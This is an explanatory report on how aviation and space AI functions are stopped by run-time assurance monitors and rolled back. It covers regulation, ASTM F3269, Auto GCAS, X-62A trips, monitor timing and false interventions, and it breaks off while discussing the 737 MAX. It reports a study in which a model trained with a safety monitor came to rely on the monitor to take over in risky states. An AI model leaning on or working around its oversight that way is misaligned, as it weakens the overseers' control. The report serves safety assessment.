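# Testing whether an AI system in an aircraft or spacecraft can be stopped or rolled back

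## The AI functions, the two controls and the rules that apply

Some functions on aircraft and spacecraft now come from machine learning. Engineers fit a model, usually a neural network, to a large set of examples and install the result, rather than writing out the steps of the program. In civil aviation, the candidates include guidance to a runway from camera images, automatic taxiing and a cockpit aid that suggests radio frequencies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) included all three as use cases in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Anyone who assesses such a function has to determine whether something or someone can stop the model in time if it goes wrong in flight, and whether the operator can put the earlier version back.

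An *inhibit* stops the model's output from acting on the vehicle in flight by blocking, limiting or replacing it. It applies to one vehicle and must work within seconds, sometimes less. A *rollback* replaces an installed software or model version with an earlier approved one. It takes hours to weeks and often applies to a whole fleet, because every aircraft that received a bad update has the same fault.

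A manufacturer may have a good way to stop an AI function but no way to roll it back, or the reverse. An archive of earlier models does not help an aircraft that is already drifting off the runway. Inhibiting the function can help at that moment, but the faulty model is still installed for the next landing. The difference is slightly smaller for spacecraft because their operators load software by radio during flight, but an upload is still far too slow to stop a bad thruster command.

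### A runway-alignment function

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, describe a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft's nose onto the runway centreline after touchdown. They work at General Electric companies and wrote the report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which published it in July 2026 as research and not as policy. The system might one day serve as a backup when the pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. It works in four steps:

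1. Three cameras, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing, photograph the runway and pre-process the pictures.
2. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem. An input filter at the entrance rejects pictures that fall outside what the network saw in training.
3. The network turns each remaining picture into two numbers: *d*, the sideways distance from the centreline, and *θ*, the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline.
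4. The flight management system takes the three pairs of numbers, settles on a correction and sends commands to the autopilot, which steers.

The network is tiny, with four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons leading to two outputs. Pre-processing shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Its developers trained the network on 179,327 pictures from a flight simulator, all of one aircraft type on one runway in four kinds of light. On test pictures, the combined squared error of the two outputs was between 2.7 and 3.7 for morning, afternoon and overcast skies, and 15.7 at night. The simulated camera was on the right wing, so the data do not cover two of the three camera positions in the proposed design. This gap matters little because the purpose was to try out a safety argument, but the error figures should not be read as evidence that the function works.

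The hazard analysis by Paul and colleagues is more useful to an assessor. It rates both incorrect lateral steering and loss of lateral steering as catastrophic. Switching the model off during the landing roll is therefore unsafe unless a pilot or another controller steers instead. The input filter creates the same problem. When it rejects an image, the network produces no output, and if all three subsystems produce no output at the same time, the flight management system receives no lateral correction from the cameras.

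The design requires the flight management system to announce a failure when the corrections from all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This comes close to an inhibit, but the announcement does not itself take control away from anything. A pilot, or some other function if nobody is on board, has to act on it. The check also misses cases where all three networks agree on the same wrong answer, which is a real possibility if they all learned from the same pictures. At landing speed, whether the warning comes in time depends on how long ten cycles last. Paul and colleagues present the triple arrangement as a simple, notional example, so these gaps are not a serious criticism of their work, but an assessor would begin testing there.

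The architecture also means that a rollback has to take image pre-processing into account. Paul and colleagues warn that properties verified before approval may no longer hold unless images in service receive exactly the same pre-processing as those used for development and qualification. An operator who restores an earlier network but keeps newer camera software may therefore not get the earlier behaviour back.

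### Why a network resists line-by-line checking

Developers of conventional avionics software rely heavily on traceability. Under DO-178C, the usual guidance for airborne software, they write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, and then show which code implements which requirement, so that a reviewer can trace from requirements to code or back.

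In the runway example, traceability breaks down below the requirement for the neural network. At system level, the perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's. One level down, the network must compute that angle from a filtered picture. At the next level, a conventional developer would specify the geometry or the image processing. Paul and colleagues instead specify the training data, which must include every known, non-adversarial variation of the input that could affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions. Training produced the algorithm as thousands of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. They cite the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of August 2024 on this point. On that account, the learned algorithm is the counterpart of the low-level requirements, and engineers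 cannot always trace parts of a network back to requirements.

This makes one safety property, Innocuity, especially hard to show. Paul and colleagues build their argument on the three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for another route to approval. Intent means that the specified behaviour matches what the stakeholders want. Correctness means that the product does what its makers specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable impact. A developer who cannot identify the parts of a network cannot check them for surplus ones. Paul and colleagues therefore take a more conservative approach. They require the developer to identify the ways the component can fail and to show that a requirement deals with each, either inside the component or downstream of it.

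They concede that such a list is hard to prove complete, and that a network may misread an ordinary image unlike any in its training set. The perception subsystem cannot detect that error by itself, because it has no information beyond its training data. Safety therefore depends heavily on the equipment around the network, including whatever can inhibit it. Paul and colleagues list robust detection of model failures at run time as an open question.

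The *design assurance level* (DAL), a letter from A to E, sets how rigorously developers must specify, build and verify a function, and therefore how much evidence they must provide. The letter depends on the severity of the function's worst failure, with A for failures that could be catastrophic, D for those with minor effects and E for those with no effect on safety. Severity also determines a numerical limit, separate from the DAL, on how often the failure may occur. This limit is hard to apply to a neural network because, according to Paul and colleagues, how to estimate a model's failure probability is another open question.

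Their earlier work dealt with a level D function. For runway alignment they assumed level A, which changed the design as well as the paperwork. A single subsystem would have left no way to catch a wrong answer during the landing, so they used three and also placed a requirement on the flight management system.

### EASA's levels of AI

An inhibit also depends on whether a person is there to use it. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) set out four levels of AI based on the relationship between the system and its human user. The descriptions of these levels imply how each one affects an inhibit.

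| Level | What the AI does | Consequence for an inhibit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions | No output acts on the vehicle, so there is little to inhibit |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | The person can disregard the output, if they notice that it is wrong |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A person can override it, given enough warning and time |
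| 3 | Carries out automated operations with limited or no human intervention in real time | An automatic mechanism has to do most or all of the work |

When EASA (2026) opened its latest concept paper for comment, it described Level 3 as covering operations in which the user may be remotely present or not present at all. Paul and colleagues use the label 3B for operation with no human. They consider the runway function both at that level and at Level 2, where a person can override the flight management system and autopilot, and they assign DAL A in both cases. Having someone who could take over therefore does not lower the assurance level, which seems right for a failure that happens during a landing roll.

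### The state of the rules

The European rules start from the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the basic EU regulation on aviation safety. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of those requirements, Article 14, is directly relevant to inhibition because it says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output or interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. The Act does not specify how quickly an aircraft's crew must be able to do this or how to test that they can.

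EASA published the NPA on 10 November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported. The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The version of the runway function with no human on board would therefore fall outside it.

The NPA is also generic. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, sets out four subtasks: a framework, general guidance on complying with it, and two later rounds of changes to the rules of particular aviation domains. Those later changes matter most for the two controls. The regulations to be amended include those on initial airworthiness, under which an authority would judge an inhibit as part of a new design. They also include those on continuing airworthiness and information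 security, which affect how an operator updates or restores software in service.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to begin that domain work, but at the end of May 2026 its public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, showed no such proposal. EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026) concerns environmental protection, and in its September paper EASA still mentioned only NPA 2025-07. The underlying legislation has also been changing. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) adopted a resolution on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that amends both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation to simplify how the AI rules take effect.

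Alongside the rulemaking, EASA issues concept papers. It released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August, and a consolidation phase comes next. This issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Concept papers are not law, and EASA said in Issue 02, the 2024 edition, that the document was not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The papers can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to their material in a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and an applicant will settle a particular certification question. By the time of its 2023 roadmap, EASA was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover.

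An industry working group run jointly by EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International, has been drafting a standard process for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI (ED-324/ARP6983). In 2024, EASA said the standard was still being written and expected to draw on it when completing its own list of acceptable ways to comply.

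The US FAA's roadmap is a plan for assuring AI and contains no binding requirements. Paul and colleagues were still citing version 1, from August 2024, in July 2026. They take from it the principle that developers should use existing standards wherever these fit. They therefore propose a hybrid approach, in which developers assure the network through the Overarching Properties and can use the established standards for the conventional hardware and software around it.

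All this guidance touches on the two controls without saying how to test them. In its September 2026 account of the framework, EASA asks for a workable human role that includes alerting, override and recovery, and says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It lists configuration control as part of AI assurance and warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates. It also suggests questions an authority could ask an applicant, such as whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and how the operator will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift and cyber threats after deployment. These questions are sensible, but an applicant could answer all of them in writing without having forced a model to fail and timed the response. NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 are also still proposals, so any clause in them on override, fallback, monitoring or model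 change may be revised before it becomes binding.

Neither EASA's account nor the General Electric report describes a complete exercise in which a model fails, something inhibits it and the operator then restores an earlier version. Paul and colleagues explicitly leave open the manner, tool and procedure for producing the evidence. Assessors have to combine methods from several disciplines. Much of the method for testing an automatic inhibit comes from run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and intervenes before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. Flight test teams have long experience of staging failures in front of pilots. Security testers know how to attack an update, and certification specialists know how to fit the results into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the experience in these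 fields comes from conventional software, which fails for different reasons than AI models do, but engineers can inhibit and roll back both by the same means.

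## How an automatic inhibit works

An automatic inhibit has to detect that a model is leading the vehicle into danger and transfer control to something safer without waiting for a person. The usual design is run-time assurance (RTA). Designers cannot fully verify the model before flight, so they surround it with simpler equipment that they can verify.

Control engineers had the idea of an automatic inhibit well before neural networks reached aircraft. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify and a simpler, verified one that performs less well. The high-performance controller runs the vehicle until it threatens to break a safety limit, then the simpler one takes over.

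ASTM International, a standards organisation, wrote this architecture into a standard for drones in 2017 and revised the standard in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), covers any function whose developers have not followed accepted aerospace methods. Such functions include neural networks and off-the-shelf autopilots.

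### The steps of an intervention

Under F3269-21, an intervention runs as follows:

1. An input manager checks incoming data before the monitor or the backup controller uses it. It would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example, and it compares measurements with one another for consistency.
2. The monitor compares the model's output, the vehicle's behaviour or both with a trigger threshold.
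3. When either crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a backup controller, which ASTM calls a recovery function.
4. A switch connects that controller to the vehicle. The switch obeys only the monitor and passes on exactly one source of commands at any time.
5. If the model's behaviour becomes acceptable again, the monitor may return control to it.

The trigger threshold is set inside the actual safety limit, which ASTM calls the predefined bound. Crossing the threshold starts a recovery, and the gap between the two has to be wide enough for the whole intervention to finish before the vehicle reaches the bound. If the vehicle crosses the bound, the RTA system has failed.

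The model resumes control if the backup controller brings the vehicle back inside the threshold, but sometimes the backup controller can only hold the vehicle between the threshold and the bound, and has to keep control. An assessor therefore can't learn how long the backup controller can control the vehicle by itself from a test campaign in which the model always gets control back.

The monitor, switch and backup controller must be as trustworthy as the function they protect. Nagarajan and colleagues say that if the function needs design assurance level A, the RTA equipment around it does too. An RTA design for the General Electric runway system would still require the most rigorous engineering, but on components that conventional methods can handle. ASTM adds that designers should not use RTA to make up for a badly designed function.

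### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The in-service example of this architecture is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on US Air Force F-16s since autumn 2014. It contains no machine learning, and the untrusted function it guards is the human pilot. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

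*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an intervention by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

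The system continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the recovery begins. It ends, and the pilot regains control, as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognised it from their own training.

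The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem that supports it has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS can't protect the aircraft while it is inactive, so an assessor has to ask whether the aircraft could need it in any of those states.

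### Explicit and predictive monitors

An explicit monitor checks the vehicle's state against a safe region that engineers worked out before flight. A predictive monitor, which Hobbs and colleagues call implicit, simulates the backup controller during operation and checks whether it would still succeed. Auto GCAS uses a predictive monitor.

One illustration is a car driving towards a wall. If the car travels at speed *v*, can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, it can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. An explicit monitor needs only this formula. At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², stopping takes 10 metres. A car 9 metres from the wall at that speed can no longer avoid the collision, so a monitor that only checked for contact would react too late to prevent it.

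A predictive monitor would simulate full braking from the car's present position and speed. It would let the driver continue if the whole simulated path stayed within the safety limits and ended in a *backup set*, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. For a car, this means standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers might use a circular flight path clear of terrain. For a spacecraft near another, they might use an orbit that keeps the two apart without thrust.

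Explicit monitors need little computing power in flight, but calculating the safe region becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. The available methods often produce a region much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Predictive monitors adapt more easily to a changing environment, but their forecasts become less accurate further into the future. They also usually check a series of points along the path and may miss a brief violation between two of them. A useful test is to make the vehicle heavier or slower to respond than the monitor's model assumes and see whether the predicted recovery still works.

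### Switching and filtering

A Simplex switch replaces the model's command entirely. A filter changes it by as little as possible. In *active set invariance filtering*, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It takes the model's command *u*₀ and finds the command *u* that

minimises |*u* − *u*₀|², subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here *h* measures the remaining safety margin and equals zero at the edge of the safe region. The function α increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero, so the margin can shrink quickly far from the edge but cannot shrink at the edge.

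Filters intervene smoothly, without jolting the passengers or the actuators, but they need more computation and a model of how each command affects the margin. A tester can time a switch because it acts at a clear moment, but a filter may adjust commands slightly for minutes, so the tester has to record how much it changed each one.

A filter protects only against the hazards that its constraints describe. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) encountered this limit in *Bridging the Gap* when they worked out how a filtered neural-network controller could meet US military airworthiness criteria. One criterion requires developers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. An argument about the filter could only partly satisfy this criterion because a filter that keeps an aircraft inside a geofence, for example, does not protect it from other aircraft inside the fence.

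Designers can combine a filter with a switch. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, enforced 14 safety constraints on simulated satellites, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. They used a filter where the mathematics allowed it and a switch for the remaining constraints, such as fuel use. They also found that a model trained with RTA switched on came to depend on it to take over in risky states, unless the training penalised interventions. Such a model would need the inhibit more often in service and would be more dangerous if the inhibit failed.

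### Recovery, reversion and handing control back

A recovery manoeuvre, like the one in Auto GCAS, gets the vehicle out of immediate danger and then ends. Reversion gives the task to another controller, which continues it, perhaps less well. The runway-alignment function needs reversion because something has to keep steering the aircraft.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the model. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears. If the model then repeats its mistake, control can pass back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. A *latched* system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a clear course or a decision by a human operator. ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching and accepts that returning control to the model may sometimes be undesirable. If a fault is persistent, it seems safer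 to keep the model inhibited until a person has looked at it, because the vehicle's recovery does not remove the cause.

### Acting in time

An inhibit works only if

detection time + decision time + switching time + recovery time < time to violation.

The time to violation is the time from the start of the fault until the vehicle would cross the safety limit if nothing intervened. ASTM requires designers to quantify the whole chain, from sensor input to the end of the recovery, but sets no values because they depend on the vehicle.

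Suppose a vehicle follows a runway with 5 metres to spare on each side, and its model develops a constant heading error of 5 degrees. The vehicle then drifts sideways at about 0.087 (sin 5°) times its forward speed. Its monitor takes 3 seconds to confirm a fault, the decision and switching take 0.2 seconds, and the backup controller takes 2 seconds to straighten the vehicle.

| | At 10 m/s | At 60 m/s |
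|---|---|---|
| Sideways drift | 0.87 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| Time to use up the 5 m margin | 5.7 s | 0.96 s |
| Time for the whole intervention | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Result | In time | Too late |

At 60 m/s, the vehicle leaves the runway two seconds before the monitor confirms a problem. A faster monitor alone would not fix this, because even if detection and switching were instant, the vehicle would drift another 5.2 metres while the backup controller straightened it. The designer would have to trigger at a smaller heading error, speed up the recovery or forbid the function at that speed.

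The same arithmetic applies to the runway system of Paul and colleagues, which announces a failure after ten consecutive cycles of disagreement. If the system ran at 10 cycles per second, ten cycles would use up the entire margin in the 60 m/s case. At 100 cycles per second, they would use about half a metre. Any time a pilot then needs to respond adds to the delay. Testers should therefore time the chain at the highest approved speed and with the worst plausible error, because an average that includes easier runs can hide failures.

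### Missed and false interventions

Monitors often wait before acting because sensors are noisy. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and noise pushes one reading in a hundred over the threshold. If the monitor acted on single readings, it would intervene falsely about every ten seconds. Requiring three consecutive readings over the threshold would reduce that to about once every 28 hours and delay the response by only 0.2 seconds. This calculation assumes the readings are independent. A shadow on a runway affects many camera frames in a row, so in practice the improvement is smaller and the monitor may have to wait longer.

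Designers can gain time by moving the threshold further inside the safety limit, but the monitor will then stop more safe output. The effect of a false stop depends on the function. A false halt while taxiing blocks the taxiway for a while, but a false inhibit during the landing roll could remove steering, a loss that Paul and colleagues rated as catastrophic.

False interventions can also lead to missed ones. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said that a single unnecessary fly-up would probably cause pilots to switch Auto GCAS off, leaving them with no protection.

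The developers of Auto GCAS used a 1995 study to decide when an automatic recovery would count as a nuisance. In the study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The developers expressed the timing as *time available*, where zero means a recovery that would just scrape the ground, and chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system therefore has a 1.5-second window in which it can act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft hit the ground.

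A neural network has no comfort limit, so designers of an AI inhibit must set the start of this window some other way, such as by how many needless interruptions the operator can tolerate. ASTM recommends including an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification, but leaves the number to the designer.

### A backup that is safe wherever it starts

Taking control away from a model helps only if the backup controller can handle the situation it takes over. Stopping may be safe on an empty taxiway but dangerous on an active runway. The model may also have left the vehicle in an unusual attitude or with too little fuel for the planned escape.

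F3269-21 deals with this problem through *coverage*. For each backup controller, designers work out the set of states *B* in which it can keep the vehicle safe. For each monitor, they work out the set of states *M* in which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage *D* is the overlap:

*D* = (*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

The function may operate only inside *D*. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if part of its intended operation falls outside *D*, the designers must either forbid that part or develop another monitor or backup controller for it.

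The timing condition complicates this, because the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor confirms the fault. The backup controller must be able to keep the vehicle safe starting from wherever it is when the switch operates, which may be well past the threshold. In the runway example, the drift is 2.8 metres at 10 m/s and almost 17 metres at 60 m/s.

Engineers differ on whether the backup controller needs verification. ASTM requires it, but Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which an unverified program, possibly another neural network, proposes escape paths and a monitor checks each one. The vehicle keeps the last path that passed and follows it if the program fails to find a new one. This allows more capable backups, but it relies more heavily on the monitor's predictions. Another aircraft may have moved into a path that was clear a few seconds ago.

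### Monitored taxiing

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early example from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the taxiway or runway centreline. Three monitors estimated the same position using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial measurements. A selector used whichever estimate had the highest confidence. The system could then command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

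To provoke interventions, Collins deliberately trained its networks badly. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at 4 p.m., and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. This is a good way to create demands because the network produces the errors, so the tester does not have to invent them. Cofer's slides do not give the number of trials or the rates of missed or false interventions, so they show that the design can work but not how often.

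Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because other sensors can measure the same distance and the aircraft can stop.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a monitor that chooses among two neural networks and a conventional fallback. They worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, entirely in a flight simulator. The monitor reads its signals once a second and checks rules about the aircraft, the camera and the networks. If the active network breaks a rule, the monitor switches to the other network if that one can do the job, and to the fallback if it can't.

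Many of the rules come from simulated failures. One network steered better overall, but the other was less sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the lens, so the monitor switches networks when dirt appears there. The network tested at different times of day had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. After 2 p.m., the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and the tracking effectively stopped working. The monitor allows the function to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The reported decline begins half an hour before that period ends, so an assessor should ask why the limit is not earlier.

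The timing condition also matters in another rule, which lets an aircraft already near the right edge keep pointing right for up to ten seconds. In their analysis, He and Schumann used a deviation of 40 feet, about 12 metres, as a safety limit. With a steady 5-degree error at an assumed speed of 10 m/s, the aircraft would drift 8.7 metres in those ten seconds. To stay within the limit, the rule would have to start counting less than 3.5 metres from the centreline, and even that leaves no time for the recovery. At lower speeds or with smaller errors, ten seconds may be acceptable.

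A second network used as a replacement may keep the aircraft moving, but it would not qualify as a backup controller under F3269-21 because nobody has assured it. He and Schumann argue that the monitor can confirm that the replacement performs safely. That depends on how well the rules cover the ways the replacement can fail, so the conventional fallback still has to work from every state in which both networks might fail the checks.

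### NASA's drone flights

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes NASA Langley Research Center's flight tests of a similar architecture on a drone with eight motors. The software monitored an ordinary commercial autopilot, so the flights are evidence about the inhibit but not about machine learning. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the software only logged what it would have done. In 54 further flights, up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot. Logging first lets engineers find false interventions and wrong priorities without risking the aircraft.

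The software commanded the drone to hover if it came within 50 feet of an obstacle, to fly to an assigned landing point if it lost the pilot's radio link, and to land immediately if its battery had less than 200 seconds left. If several hazards occurred together, landing immediately took priority, followed by flying to the landing point and then hovering. The buildings and crowds were virtual. The team also set a constant high wind in the software, so that flying over a virtual crowd would be enough to trigger a response without damage to a real motor.

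Ancel and colleagues describe two flights in detail. In the first, the software intervened four times: two hovers near buildings, one diversion to the landing point and one immediate landing. In the second, it intervened six times, and the autopilot's own safety function responded once to a weak radio signal. The sixth intervention was for a low battery, which the ground operator confirmed.

Before the immediate landing in the first flight, the pilot had disconnected the software from the autopilot. The software was already recommending a landing when the pilot reconnected it. It then correctly commanded the landing over a competing recommendation to hover, but the event provides no evidence that it would have detected the hazard in time.

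The software triggered that landing because the drone was over a dense crowd. A controlled descent may be better than an uncontrolled fall, but it could still hurt people underneath. The backup is therefore not safe to use in every state. Testing with virtual crowds lets engineers find such cases without putting anyone at risk.

Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded nearly immediately in almost all cases, with no significant delays. They did not set out to test how it performed after changing mode, and the pilot took over after each manoeuvre, so the flights do not show how long a full recovery takes. The drone also had no independent, assured backup controller. Every emergency manoeuvre ran on the same autopilot that the software was monitoring, so the software would have had nothing to switch to if that autopilot had lost control of the drone.

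### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to fly machine-learned agents in its Air Combat Evolution programme. Defense One (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. They culminated in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted one at close range.

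Two separate controls could stop the AI, one automatic and one manual. According to The Air Current, the automatic system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 flight limits. If the aircraft comes close to any of them, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves with a switch.

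Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip a pilot has to "take a breath for a second", because things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. Gray considered the system very effective, but his description shows that recovery takes time even when the inhibit works perfectly.

The safety trips were independent of the AI, so the team could change the AI quickly. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained it daily, reprogrammed the aircraft overnight and changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. They left the trips unchanged. One of the main attractions of RTA is that engineers do not need to verify the protection again every time they change the model.

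Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, stated that no pilot had to use the switch in any of the dogfights, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported the same. This reflects well on the AI, but it is not evidence that the switch would have worked in time. The statement covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and does not include how often the automatic trips operated. An assessor would need the flight records to find out whether the AI ever caused a trip and how long each recovery took.

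On a later flight, on 3 May 2024, the X-62A carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, through a simulated engagement. FlightGlobal reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The flight added to the experience with the AI, but again did not require anyone on board to take control.

The Air Force intends to use what it learns for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and expects to field more than a thousand of these uncrewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. On the X-62A, a safety trip ends by giving control to a pilot in the cockpit. The uncrewed aircraft could use similar limits and a similar stabilising step, but they would need another controller to take over.

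## Whether a person can take control in time

The X-62A's safety pilots had a switch that would disconnect the AI, and nobody needed it in the dogfights. The switch gave them *formal authority*, meaning that the aircraft had a working control and a named person had permission to use it. *Effective authority* also requires that person to notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene and act before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. An inspector can confirm formal authority from drawings, procedures and a check that the switch works, but assessors have to expose people to a failure and time their responses to establish effective authority.

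### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

A person must meet the same timing condition as an automatic inhibit, but people respond more slowly than monitors, and their response times vary more. A test team can divide the person's response into four steps and time each one from the start of the fault.

| Step | What the tester records | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | First look at the relevant display, first remark or first correction | Another alert masks the fault, or it grows too slowly to attract attention |
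| Understand | The fault the crew name and the checklist they open | The crew treat a symptom as the cause |
| Decide | The moment they commit to taking control | They wait for the function to correct itself |
| Act | The moment they use the control, and the moment the vehicle is safe again | They correct too little, or the vehicle is already beyond recovery |

Published measurements of pilot response times are scarce because manufacturers usually keep theirs private. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the literature for the FAA in *Human Factors Information and Processes*. The most useful general figures they found came from simulator studies of one aircraft in the early 1980s. When an alert required immediate action, pilots took eight to eleven seconds to respond. They took two to three seconds to detect the alert, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to start doing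 it. More than half of the time was spent deciding, and a louder alarm would not shorten that step.

A pilot response time of 11 seconds is too slow for the vehicle in the earlier runway example, which used up its 5-metre margin in 5.7 seconds with a 5-degree heading error at 10 m/s. If recovery took another two seconds, the vehicle would stay on the runway with the same heading error only below about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h. A pilot already watching the centreline with hands on the controls could well react faster, so an assessor would need measurements for that task.

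Other situations take longer. When US investigators simulated whether the Airbus A320 that ditched in the Hudson River could have reached an airport, they allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognise the bird strike, work out how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. Cardosi and colleagues point out that this figure was not based on referenced data either.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of effective authority involves conventional software. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported an angle above a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose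 down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

Pilots could stop MCAS in two ways. Trim switches on each control wheel stopped or reversed the stabiliser's movement, but if the high angle-of-attack reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. This control was unlatched, in the terms used for automatic inhibits. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor until someone switched it back on. While it was off, the pilots had to trim by hand.

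*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of unwanted MCAS operation. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with ordinary control inputs and immediately trim away the extra force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing therefore rated unwanted MCAS operation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the supporting systems had to be.

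Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have used. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause.

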